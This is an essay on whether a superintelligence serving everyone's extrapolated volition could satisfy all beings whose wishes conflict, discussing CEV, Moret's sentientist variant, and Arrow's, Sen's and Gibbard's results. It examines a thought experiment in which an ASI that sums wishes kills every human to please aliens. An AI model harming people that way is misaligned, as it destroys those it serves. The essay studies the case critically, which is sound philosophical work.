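# Whether a superintelligence could satisfy everyone's extrapolated volition when their wishes conflict

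## What the question asks

Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer under good conditions. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed it as the goal of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Such an ASI would work out what the members of some group would want on reflection and act on that, rather than follow orders or a list of moral rules from its programmers. But the members of a group often want incompatible things, and they may still want them after any amount of reflection. The question is whether an ASI could nevertheless find an outcome good enough for every member.

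The question came up in an online discussion about animals and AI. The philosopher Adrià Moret had argued in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that takes into account the extrapolated volitions of all sentient beings, meaning all beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. One reader replied with a thought experiment. Suppose humanity meets an expanding alien civilisation, much older and larger than its own, whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. There are so many aliens that their combined distaste outweighs both the suffering of humans at being killed and the human will to live. On their own, the aliens would do nothing about it, because they cooperate badly, no individual cares enough to act, and defence is easier than attack. An ASI built to Moret's design would have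 none of these limitations, and the reader expected it to kill every human as soon as it found out about the aliens. Would it be unreasonable for a human to object?

Another participant liked the case but thought it was a problem for extrapolated volition in general. Combining a group's values into one set that determines the entire future risks mob rule, even if the group includes only humans.

Moret answered that it is unclear whether there are any possible scenarios in which the ASI cannot satisfy all the included beings adequately, and how likely such scenarios are if they exist. He added that failures of cooperation between powerful agents threaten every ambitious proposal of this kind, and that he had claimed only pro-tanto reasons for his own, meaning reasons that count in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The rejoinder was that optimising for one thing potentially sacrifices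 another, so some conflicts may dissolve, but there is still a trade-off somewhere.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of extrapolating volitions for this purpose comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with an example. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. "Volition" is Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

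In the box example, Fred would choose well if he knew one more fact. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, working out what he would want the code of a superintelligence to look like follows the same principle but requires a far longer extrapolation. He would need years of education, he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and he might have to become smarter.

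Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on humanity's extrapolated volitions where they cohere. He describes it as what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured further together. Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, and thinking faster covers what a person would realize with another week on the problem or more brainpower. To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In truth Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the wish to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The last condition reflects the fact that people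 change through their dealings with one another, so modeling each person's development in isolation would give the wrong result.

Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to limit which wishes the ASI acts on, not to predict that people will agree. Where their wishes diverge, he wants the ASI to hold back and leave options open.

CEV is an answer to what humankind wants as a whole, which is a different question from whether each human gets enough. Yudkowsky considered an AI that gives every individual their own wish. He rejected it as a starting point because separate volitions could never rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the programmers' first mistakes would be permanent, whereas a collective process could still choose the individual arrangement later. The requirement that every included being be adequately satisfied is Moret's, from the reply about the aliens. One can judge CEV by that standard,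 but Yudkowsky never promised that CEV would meet it.

### What extrapolation changes

Yudkowsky envisions a detailed model of each individual mind, so none of this happens to Fred himself. He wants to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that mind, had it think for a year, and looked at its opinions after fifty years of growing up. Moret also insists that the ASI would not upgrade the beings themselves. Doing so would suddenly raise all of them, including squirrels, to something like the ASI's own level of ability, which neither proposal calls for.

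Moret uses the distinction to answer an objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy argues that present-day humans would not accept values so far removed from their own, so CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by the AI. Moret replies that the models guide the ASI's behaviour while the actual people go on living. The models might prefer to leave those people as they are, or to enhance them gradually and in ways that keep them the same individuals.

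That still leaves a gap between the person who has to live in an outcome and the extrapolated wishes the ASI uses to judge it. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". It is short if the present person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once it was explained, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. The extrapolation can also have "spread", meaning that it yields a range of possible wishes, or "muddle", meaning that the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. So if the ASI satisfies Fred, it satisfies the Fred in its model, and the real Fred might hate the result, at least for the first few decades. If the spread is wide, there may be no definite volition for the ASI to satisfy.

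### Widening the group

Sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV), Moret's variant, applies the same procedure to a larger group. The goal is to fulfil what all present and future sentient beings would agree that they want, given much longer to think about it in more ideal circumstances. The group includes farm animals, wild animals and any digital minds that come to exist. Moret would include every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, chiefly because of the suffering an ASI might cause to beings it left out. A squirrel cannot reflect on its values, but humans cannot work out human extrapolated volition either, and in both cases the model supplies the missing capacities. Moret concedes that nobody has any idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

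At each moment, the ASI acts on the volitions of the beings that exist then. When new beings come into existence, it adds their volitions and decides again. Moret rejects a rule that looks simpler, on which the ASI serves whoever will exist after it acts, because the ASI could then create huge numbers of digital minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, satisfy those, and disregard everyone else.

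The included beings are those whose extrapolated volitions the ASI is meant to take into account. Under CEV they are the humans now alive, and under SCEV they are all sentient beings. The aliens' distaste for humans would therefore count directly under SCEV, but under CEV it would matter only as far as extrapolated humans cared about it.

Both proposals describe a target but not how to make an ASI aim at it. Yudkowsky warns that his text leaves out the technical side altogether. Moret confines himself to the choice of values and sets aside inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to hold the goal its designers chose. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. The question about conflicting wishes presupposes that these problems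 are solved, so the ASI is able and willing to pursue its target, and any wishes it leaves unsatisfied are not the result of bad engineering.

A favourable answer also does not mean that anyone should build such a superintelligence. Moret himself worries that an attempt at SCEV could misfire, for instance by creating vast numbers of digital minds and failing to detect that they suffer. He also worries that pushing for it against people who prefer a humans-only target could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

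### The question stated formally

Let X be the set of outcomes that the ASI could physically bring about. For each included being i and each outcome x, let sᵢ(x) be the degree to which x fulfils i's extrapolated volition, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let aᵢ be the level that counts as adequate for i. The volitions of the group are jointly satisfiable when

there is at least one x in X such that sᵢ(x) ≥ aᵢ for every i.

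The question is whether a superintelligence could satisfy everyone's extrapolated volition in every group of beings it might have to serve, even when their wishes conflict. If there is any group for which it could not, the answer is no.

The condition can also be stated in terms of an outcome's margin, which is the difference sᵢ(x) − aᵢ for the being that does worst relative to its own adequate level. The ASI searches X for the outcome with the largest margin. If that margin is below zero, some being will fall below its adequate level whatever the ASI does.

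The condition requires a single outcome in which every being has enough, rather than a different outcome for each being. The list of beings must be fixed before the ASI picks the outcome, so anyone the ASI kills still counts, with whatever score they receive for dying. Otherwise, an ASI could meet the condition by killing everyone who was discontented, a loophole similar to the one Moret closed involving easily pleased digital minds.

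In an example with invented numbers, each alien scores 0.98 while humans exist and 1 when they do not, and each of 8 billion humans scores 0.9 alive and 0 dead. Killing the humans lowers their total score by 7.2 billion. With a trillion aliens, it raises the aliens' total by 20 billion, so an ASI that maximises the sum kills the humans. Under the condition above, if 0.95 is adequate for an alien and 0.8 for a human, leaving the humans alone satisfies everybody, however many aliens there are. If only a score of 1 is adequate for an alien, neither sparing the humans nor killing them satisfies everybody, and the ASI can meet the condition only if X contains another option that does.

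So the number of aliens, which decides the outcome of the thought experiment, affects the formal question only where more beings means fewer resources for each. The condition compares each being only with its own adequate level, so no one has to decide how many alien irritations equal one human death, as a sum would require.

How much X contains depends on what the ASI can do. Moret relied on this point when replying to a critic who feared that the interests of some 20 quadrillion ants would outweigh those of humans. He replied that an ASI pursuing SCEV would cause human extinction only if, however much it improved itself, it were physically impossible to reach a more coherent result that respected more humans' volitions. He called this unlikely but possible, and something to worry about.

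### Possibility, likelihood and what to do

People who argue about the aliens tend to run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether an unsatisfiable case is conceivable. A single consistent example, however far-fetched, would show that it is. In that example, some beings would have wishes that survive extrapolation, and no feasible outcome would be adequate for all of them.

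Whether such a case will arise depends on which beings exist or will exist, and on what they would still want after long reflection. Invented examples are therefore of little help. Nobody has yet extrapolated a mind in the way CEV requires, so any evidence has to be indirect.

How a superintelligence should act when people's extrapolated volitions conflict is a moral question. Answering it means choosing an aggregation rule, a rule that turns many volitions into one choice.

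Moret's reply deals with possibility and likelihood, while the thought experiment is mostly about the aggregation rule. The ASI kills the humans because it aggregates by summing, and nothing in the story excludes an outcome that both sides could have accepted. An ASI with a bad rule may sacrifice someone needlessly, but even one with an excellent rule cannot pick an outcome that does not exist. The rejoinder about trade-offs conflates these issues. Optimising for one thing *can* mean less of another, but that does not establish that anyone must end up with less than enough.

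### Full satisfaction, adequate satisfaction and fair compromise

Suppose two families own a valley together. One wants to flood it to make a lake, and the other wants to keep the forest. Both care about this particular valley, so a copy somewhere else would satisfy neither.

Full satisfaction would mean a score of 1 for both families, which no outcome provides. Adequate satisfaction might still be possible, because a small lake at the lower end could give the first family enough lake and leave the second enough forest, though each would have liked more.

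The families' wishes could also be less flexible, so that any flooding ruins the valley for the second family and a lake covering less than half of it is pointless to the first. No outcome would then be adequate for both, but they might still agree on a fair compromise, such as tossing a coin, or flooding half of the valley and paying the second family a large sum for its loss. Whether they consider the compromise fair will depend on the baseline, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. If the valley stays forest by default, the second family gives something up in any deal that includes a lake, but if the first family may flood all of it by default, the same deal is a concession to the second.

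Two parties can both accept a settlement as fair even if it leaves one or both of them below the level that counts as enough. So the claim that an ASI would surely find a fair compromise doesn't answer the question. Neither does the observation that not everyone can have everything.

The answer depends heavily on the levels aᵢ. If they are all 0, every group is jointly satisfiable, and if they are all 1, any two flatly opposed wishes are a counterexample. Moret does not define "adequately" in the reply about the aliens. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want their CEV to satisfice, meaning to look for a good enough solution rather than the best one. But he is thinking of emergency aid to a civilisation, and of a solution that suits humankind as a statistical aggregate, which he says may not correspond to the best decision of any individual. A solution that is good enough for humankind in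 that sense could still give Fred too little.

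## The view that some wishes can never be met together

Ada wants a certain lifeless planet to stay lifeless forever. Ben wants it to have life. Each wants this for its own sake, and neither would change their mind after learning every relevant fact and thinking about it for a thousand years. Nothing else the ASI could offer, such as another planet or a much longer life, would compensate whichever of them lost.

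No superintelligence can satisfy both Ada and Ben. In every outcome it could bring about, either life exists on the planet at some time from now on or it never does. The outcome is inadequate for Ada if life does exist and for Ben if it doesn't. So if two such beings are possible, the answer to the question is no.

More intelligence does not help, because the obstacle is logical. A more capable ASI has more outcomes to choose from, but P is either true or false in each of them. Moret hopes that an ASI could keep improving itself until it found a result that respected more volitions. This makes sense when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or engineering ability, but it gives no reason to expect a planet that both has life and lacks it.

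The proof doesn't need a numerical scale either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a single utility number can misrepresent what people care about, because some of their values may be incommensurable, with no common measure for trading one against the other. That would be a problem for an ASI that adds up scores, but the proof only requires that Ada and Ben can each tell whether an outcome is enough.

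Volitions conflict, in the sense that matters here, when the ASI could satisfy each one alone but not all of them together. Ada's and Ben's wishes conflict in this way, because each could come true if the other person did not exist. If Ben instead wanted a square circle, nobody could satisfy him, but that would not put him in conflict with Ada.

### Attempts to get round the proof

The ASI could not satisfy both wishes by putting life on the planet for Ben and showing Ada faked pictures of bare rock. Ada would be content, but her wish was about the planet, not her own state of mind. Similarly, Fred in Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes wanted a diamond, and a convincing piece of glass would not have met his wish. The ASI also judges outcomes by what Ada would want if she knew more, and she would then know about the faked pictures. Deception could work on someone who only wanted to feel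 that the planet was safe. Some people may discover on reflection that this was all they wanted, but then their wish never conflicted with Ben's.

The ASI cannot satisfy Ada's volition by changing her mind. Her extrapolated volition already takes into account any good argument that could change it, and in this example she still has her wish. A drug could make her content, but only by replacing the volition that the ASI was supposed to satisfy. If the ASI were free to do that, it could satisfy any group by making everyone want whatever happens anyway. It therefore has to fix the volitions, like the list of beings, before it picks the outcome. The exception is a person who on reflection would welcome the drug because she would rather lose her wish than stand in Ben's way. Such a person has a substitute that she finds adequate, which Ada is assumed to lack.

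One could also set a lower standard for "enough". Perhaps Ada has enough if she is healthy, rich and surrounded by friends, whatever she thinks about the planet. That may be a sensible standard, but it changes the question, which was whether the ASI could meet the standard Ada herself would set on reflection.

The proof is easy, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Doubting that a real person, after full reflection, would turn down every substitute for a dead planet is a reason to think such a conflict is less likely. Defending the claim that an ASI could *always* satisfy everyone requires showing that no possible group contains an Ada and a Ben, which is much harder than arguing that they are odd.

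### Why most disagreements are harmless

Gopal Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that an AI aligned with human values needs a set of outcomes that satisfies everybody within the limits of its physical resources. He warns against assuming that it would also need, or would produce, agreement on every issue. Two neighbours who disagree about whether a good Sunday is spent fishing or reading novels, for instance, can both have one. Sarma's own example is two people who each want at least one apple. Both can be satisfied if there are two apples, but a conflict may be unavoidable if there is only one.

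Sarma's two people conflict over a single apple because they have the same taste. If one of them preferred pears, a bowl with one apple and one pear would satisfy both. How much people agree is therefore a poor guide to whether they can all be satisfied, and if an ASI found deep differences between human volitions, that alone would not show that they conflict.

Whether wishes can be met together depends largely on what they are about. A self-contained wish, such as the wish for an apple, can be fulfilled by changing only the wisher's own life and surroundings. Two such wishes can conflict only by competing for the same things. A wish about others depends on how other beings live, how well they fare or what they choose. Wishes about others can conflict even when there is plenty of everything, and they need not be hostile. For example, a mother may want her son to become a doctor while his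 friend wants him to join the band.

### Six kinds of conflict

Conflicts differ in what, if anything, would remove them. The table lists six kinds and shows whether more resources, separating the parties, or compromise would help with each.

| What the conflict is about | Example | More resources | Separation | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite resources | Two people each want an apple, and there is one apple | Yes, up to the physical limit | Not by itself, since both still draw on one stock | Often, by dividing |
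| A unique object or person | Two sisters each want their grandmother's ring | Only if a copy will do | No | Sometimes, by taking turns |
| How others may live | A believer wants everybody to rest on the Sabbath, and a stranger wants to work on it | No | Only if the believer's concern stops at her own community | Sometimes, for instance by keeping work out of public view |
| Rank | 100 people each want to be among the top ten of the 100 | No | Only if the ranking of a smaller group will do | Yes, if a place for a tenth of the time is enough |
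| Harm to others | Fred wants Steve to suffer, and Steve does not want to | No | It protects Steve and thwarts Fred | Rarely, since a little suffering is too much for Steve |
| The whole world | One person wants no suffering anywhere, and another wants as much life as possible | It can make things worse | No | Yes, if painless life is possible and cheap enough |

A superintelligence would probably be good at solving shortages of ordinary goods such as apples. Scarcity becomes permanent only if someone's wish is insatiable, meaning that every extra unit of resources fulfils it further without levelling off, and a large finite share is not enough for that person.

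Whether a copy of the ring could satisfy both sisters depends on why they want it. A sister who likes how it looks will be happy with an atom-for-atom copy. If she wants the ring her grandmother wore, a copy will not satisfy her, and an ASI that shuffled the two rings and destroyed the record of which was which would only be deceiving both sisters. When the unique thing is a person, as when two men each want to be Clara's only husband, her own volition also counts. Her preference may settle whom she marries, but the man she turns down still will not get his wish.

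The believer may want the stranger to rest on Saturday because she thinks the stranger's soul is in danger. If she is wrong about that, knowing more would remove her wish. But if she simply thinks a world in which people rest together is better, there may be no mistake to correct. Even if she means well, the conflict is no easier to resolve, because the stranger still wants to spend Saturday in the workshop.

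Wishes about rank are peculiar because they can conflict as a group even when no two of them conflict, so an ASI that compared them pair by pair would miss the problem. If a hundred people each want to be in the top ten, any ten of them can succeed together, but the other 90 must then fail whatever the ASI does (leaving aside ties). Doubling everyone's wealth or talent would leave the order unchanged. Splitting the hundred into ten clubs of ten would put each of them in the top ten of a club, but this wouldn't satisfy people who care about the original ranking, though plenty of people are content to be the best chess player in their village. If they instead wanted to be in the top tenth of everybody, the ASI could create 900 new people who were happy to rank below them. This resembles the approach with easily pleased digital minds that Moret ruled out, except that here the original hundred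 would get what they wanted.

Philosophers have long used cases of hostile wishes in arguments about utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the largest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preference. Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. A utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such examples are unrealistic, because no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the desire need not be unrealistically strong, because for any given strength of feeling on each side, a large enough ratio of persecutors to victims would make the sum favour the persecutors.

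As with the aliens, if the standard is that everyone should have enough, it doesn't matter how many people hold each wish. This protects a minority from being outweighed by the total of everyone else's wishes, but it also means that a single person with implacable hatred would make it false that everyone can have enough. Ignoring hostile wishes would remove this obstacle, but the ASI would then no longer be satisfying everyone's volition.

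The last row of the table differs from Ada and Ben's case, because "no suffering anywhere" and "as much life as possible" do not contradict each other. They clash only if living things have to suffer, or if preventing their suffering uses up resources that could have supported more of them. An ASI that could make life painless with almost no extra resources would leave the second person little to object to. But if that person loves wild nature as it is now, with its parasites and predators, the two wishes still clash. Moving the two people apart would not help, because both wishes cover everything that exists.

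### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, establishes an important limit on rules for combining the wishes of a group. It does not prove that combining them is always impossible, or that any particular group is impossible to satisfy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) begins with a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Three people rank three options. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore gives no best option, since for each one a majority prefers something else.

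Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. He looked for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group, and he required five things of it:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three people and three options, and allowing ties, there are 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- It always produces a proper ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle like Condorcet's.
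- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows every time, whatever the others want.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

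This leaves open whether everyone could be satisfied. Suppose Condorcet's three voters are friends choosing a restaurant, and each is satisfied with any restaurant they score above 0.8. If all three restaurants are excellent, and each friend scores their first choice 1, their second 0.95 and their third 0.9, any restaurant would satisfy everyone. If instead each friend's third choice serves something that friend is allergic to, and scores only 0.1, every restaurant would leave somebody unsatisfied, because each is somebody's third choice. The rankings are the same in both cases, and Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a theorem about such rules can't be used to distinguish a group that an ASI could easily satisfy from one that it could not.

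Wishes can also conflict where Arrow's theorem does not apply. Ada and Ben disagree about whether a planet should have life. With only these two options, simple majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, declaring a tie when two voters disagree. But whether or not the planet has life, one of them will not get their wish.

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The test for joint satisfaction avoids this problem because it doesn't add utilities. Comparing utilities between people becomes hard to avoid only when the test fails and the ASI has to decide whose wishes will go unmet and to what extent.

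Arrow required the rule to work for every combination of rankings because people choose a rule before they know what everyone's tastes will be. The designers of an ASI would be in a similar position, since they would have to write the aggregation rule, or a procedure for choosing one, before anyone's volition had been extrapolated. Designers who know something about people's preferences in advance can require less of the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow accepted that if people care only about their own consumption, the rule need not handle any other preferences. A rule for dividing a pie among selfish people, for example, can ignore the possibility that someone wants a smaller slice. The designers of an ASI meant to serve all of humanity, or all sentient beings, would have no such knowledge to rely on.

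One response is to give up on aggregating preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the goal of aligning one powerful AI with the preferences of humanity. They propose many AI systems instead, each following norms that its stakeholders negotiate and agree on. Ada and Ben might well agree on a norm for planets, but it would still have to either allow or forbid life on this one, so even a norm that is fair to both could fail to satisfy both.

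### Sen's paradox of the prude and the lewd reader

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved a theorem in Arrow's style that bears more directly on conflicting wishes. He thought you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a nosy majority would prefer you to do the other. His theorem requires only a very weak form of this freedom, in which at least two people each have one pair of alternatives that society must rank as they do. No rule can meet this condition and the weak Pareto principle for every possible set of preferences without sometimes ranking alternatives in a circle.

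Sen's example involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would like even more for the prude to be forced to read it. The three possible outcomes are that the lewd man reads the book, the prude reads it, or nobody does. Chang presents the circle in three steps.

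1. Compare the lewd man reading the book with nobody reading it. The only difference is what the lewd man reads, so his preference decides, and he prefers to read it.
2. Compare nobody reading it with the prude reading it. Here the prude's preference decides, and he prefers that nobody read it.
3. Compare the prude reading it with the lewd man reading it. Both men prefer that the prude read it, so by the Pareto principle this is the better outcome.

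The prude reading it is therefore better than the lewd man reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prude reading it. Whichever outcome a planner chooses, another is better by one of these three comparisons.

A second copy of the book would not help, because the prude does not want one and would still object to the lewd man reading his. The paradox does not depend on ignorance either. Chang assumes that the two men's preferences are what the economist John Harsanyi called "true" preferences, those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. These are close to extrapolated volition, so Sen's problem would also arise for an ASI serving extrapolated volitions if wishes like the prude's survive the extrapolation.

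It does not follow that the two men are impossible to satisfy. Suppose their volitions have these scores, which are invented but fit the rankings:

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 1 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | 0.5 | 1 |
| The lewd reader reads it | 0 | 0.5 |

If a score of 0.5 is enough for both men, the ASI can satisfy them by having the prude read the book. If the prude needs 0.6, he is satisfied only if nobody reads it, and that outcome scores 0 for the lewd man. As with Arrow's theorem, the rankings alone don't show whether everyone can have enough.

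Sen's paradox undermines the idea that an ASI could avoid conflict by letting everyone have their way over their own life. The only outcome that respects both men's choices about their own reading is the one in which the lewd man reads the book, and it is the worst of the three for the prude. Leaving people alone satisfies those who want only that, but the prude also wants the other man not to read, and control over his own reading cannot give him that.

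### Gibbard's painted houses

In a 1974 paper the philosopher Allan Gibbard made the problem more symmetrical. In a popular version of his example, Alice and Bob are neighbors. Alice loves blue and hates red, and Bob loves green and hates yellow. They also hate each other so much that each would put up with a house in their own least favorite color if the other had to do the same.

Left to themselves, Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green, which each ranks third among the four possible combinations. Both would prefer that Alice live in a red house and Bob in a yellow one, which each ranks second, even though neither can stand the colour of their own house. The situation has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had done otherwise. If second best is adequate,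 an ASI could satisfy Alice and Bob with the red and yellow houses. If each must have their first choice, it can't satisfy both, because the best combination for each is the worst for the other.

Gibbard also found that a somewhat stronger demand for liberty can conflict with itself, even without the Pareto principle. Suppose everyone may choose the colour of their own walls, whatever colour other people's walls are. Cora wants her walls to match Dan's, and Dan wants his to differ from Cora's. Whatever the colours are, one of them has a reason and a right to repaint. This conflict has the same form as Ada and Ben's, with "the walls match" in place of P, and neither Cora nor Dan bears the other any ill will. Cora and Dan will probably stop minding about the colours, whereas Ada and Ben by hypothesis will not give up their wishes.

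### Replies to Sen

Gibbard's remedy was to make rights alienable, so that people can trade them away. The prude and the lewd reader could sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to. Everyone keeps their rights, and the two men use them to reach the outcome they both prefer. Chang defends this solution and adds that forbidding the contract would be illiberal. The philosopher Russell Hardin said Sen was plainly wrong to regard the trade as illiberal, because the right to make contracts is among the most important rights liberals recognise.

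Sen objected that the bargain might be hard to enforce, since the lewd man cannot be sure that the prude will read the book. Edi Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality*, regarded Sen's result as a disturbing feature of social choice in a free society, and Chang credits Karni with showing how parties can manipulate Gibbard's scheme by cheating. Enforcement and cheating are serious problems for human institutions but would be much less serious for an ASI, which could check whether the prude had read the book and would already know what both men wanted.

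Another of Sen's objections still applies to an ASI. Gibbard's scheme overrides personal rights whenever they conflict with the Pareto principle, so wishes about one's own life always lose to wishes about someone else's. Sen saw no good reason why they always should. Chang replies that each man's meddling wish overrides only his own private wish, which he himself ranks lower. If the prude cares more about what the lewd man reads than about what he reads himself, respecting the prude means respecting that preference.

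Sen also imagined that one of the two might be a convinced libertarian who sees no moral gain in the trade and refuses it. Chang answers that this person, all things considered, does not prefer the trade, so the two men are no longer unanimous and the Pareto principle no longer applies. Sen preserved the conflict by measuring utility by happiness, since both men might still be happier with the trade even though one rejects it. Extrapolated volition fits Chang's answer better, because a person may want, even on reflection, something other than what would make him happiest.

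Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, gave rights priority instead. In his account, people exercise their rights as they choose, their choices fix some features of the world, and society ranks only the options that remain. In Sen's example, the lewd man reads the book, although both men would have preferred that the prude read it. The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a family of game-theoretic accounts of rights to Nozick's remark. In these accounts, having a right roughly means being free to choose among certain actions, rather than having the power to decide how society ranks two outcomes. This may well be a better description of liberty, but it fails to satisfy the prude, who can be completely free in this sense and still get his worst outcome.

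The economists Hillinger and Lapham replied more bluntly that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when the choice affects the welfare of others. The lewd man's reading distresses the prude, so on their view he has no claim to it. In an answer also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), Sen called this kind of liberalism an "empty box". It would defend people's freedom to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion only as long as nobody else minded. Defining liberty that way removes the paradox, but the lewd man's wish to read still conflicts with the prude's wish that he not.

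Most of these replies concern which outcome to choose and why. Gibbard's reply also finds an outcome that both men rank above their worst, which ends the conflict if that is enough for them. The method works whenever each side cares more about something the other can give up. It doesn't help Ada and Ben, who each care about one thing and would accept nothing in exchange for it.

In 1975 Julian Blau proved that Sen's paradox can arise only when people have "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about what others do in their private lives. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people respecting one another's personal choices. An ASI built to serve people's volitions is not allowed to rewrite the prude in Sen's example to make him respect others' choices, but he might come to respect them himself if he thought for long enough.

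## Whether reflection would bring the wishes together

If enough thought would make Sen's prude stop caring what other men read, an ASI that served extrapolated volitions would have no conflict to resolve between him and the lewd reader. People who are hopeful about extrapolation expect reflection to remove much human conflict in this way.

People would not have to agree for one outcome to satisfy them all. A prude could still find a book disgusting, as long as he came to regard another man's reading it as none of his business. Reflection only has to remove the wishes that no single outcome could satisfy together, or make the people who hold them content with less.

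### Why wishes might cohere

Under CEV, wishes count where they "cohere rather than interfere", and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think that extrapolation would make them cohere more. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts. If one villager wants a dam because he expects it to stop the floods, and another opposes it because she expects it to burst, a survey of the rock may settle the disagreement. In other cases, people have settled for a poor solution, and with more thought they would find a plan that suits everyone. People also act on impulses, such as Fred's hatred of Steve, that would matter less if they were the people they wished to be.

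Yudkowsky also argues that even a modest amount of goodwill across humanity could outweigh a lot of hatred. In his example, the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out because the two groups want opposite things, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

The argument that hatreds cancel out while love adds up is about the sum of people's wishes. If a million people on each side of a border want the other side gone, their wishes cancel in the sum, but two million people still do not get what they want. Wishes that come from love can also conflict. A believer who wants a stranger to rest on the Sabbath may love him dearly, and two parents can love the same daughter and want incompatible lives for her.

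The point about factual mistakes is better, because correcting a false belief can remove a wish altogether, so that nobody has to go without. But learning more can also create conflicts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a woman named Cindy who tries to raise average wellbeing, but would switch to raising the total if she knew more about the strange implications of her goal. Carlsmith uses her to show how a person's present values can seem mistaken. Her correction would also make it harder for an ASI to satisfy everyone. A small population can have a very high average, but more resources can always support more happy people, so her new wish could never be fully satisfied.

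Reflection could give many people new wishes that conflict. A farmer who has never thought about other galaxies has no wishes about them that could clash with anyone else's. After a thousand years of reflection, he and his neighbour may each have firm views about what should fill those galaxies, and they may disagree.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's measures of spread, muddle and distance also determine how much weight a wish gets. A wish counts for less if it is hard to predict (spread), contradicts itself (muddle), or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). Yudkowsky describes a middle range between the wishes people would readily accept and those they would find incomprehensible. People would accept the wishes in this range only after long education and argument, but would then find them obvious. Fred giving up his wish to kill Steve is an example.

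Taking into account someone's wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. A man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if he is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty affects thousands of other decisions.

Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly objects. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to block an action than to get one approved, especially when the wishes behind it are distant. Suppose people's remote future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, though it may not justify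 filling their lives with cheesecake.

Where the extrapolation gives no clear answer, he wants the ASI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense. In that case, he would let the system extrapolate further, or try the steps in one other order, and have a human "Last Judge" check the result. If the wishes still did not cohere, the attempt should fail.

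CEV does not depend on reflection removing every conflict, and Yudkowsky has a sensible plan for the conflicts that remain, but the plan does not satisfy everybody. If the ASI holds back because Ada and Ben disagree, the planet stays lifeless, which is what Ada wanted. Waiting would not change either of their minds, because they have already done all their thinking.

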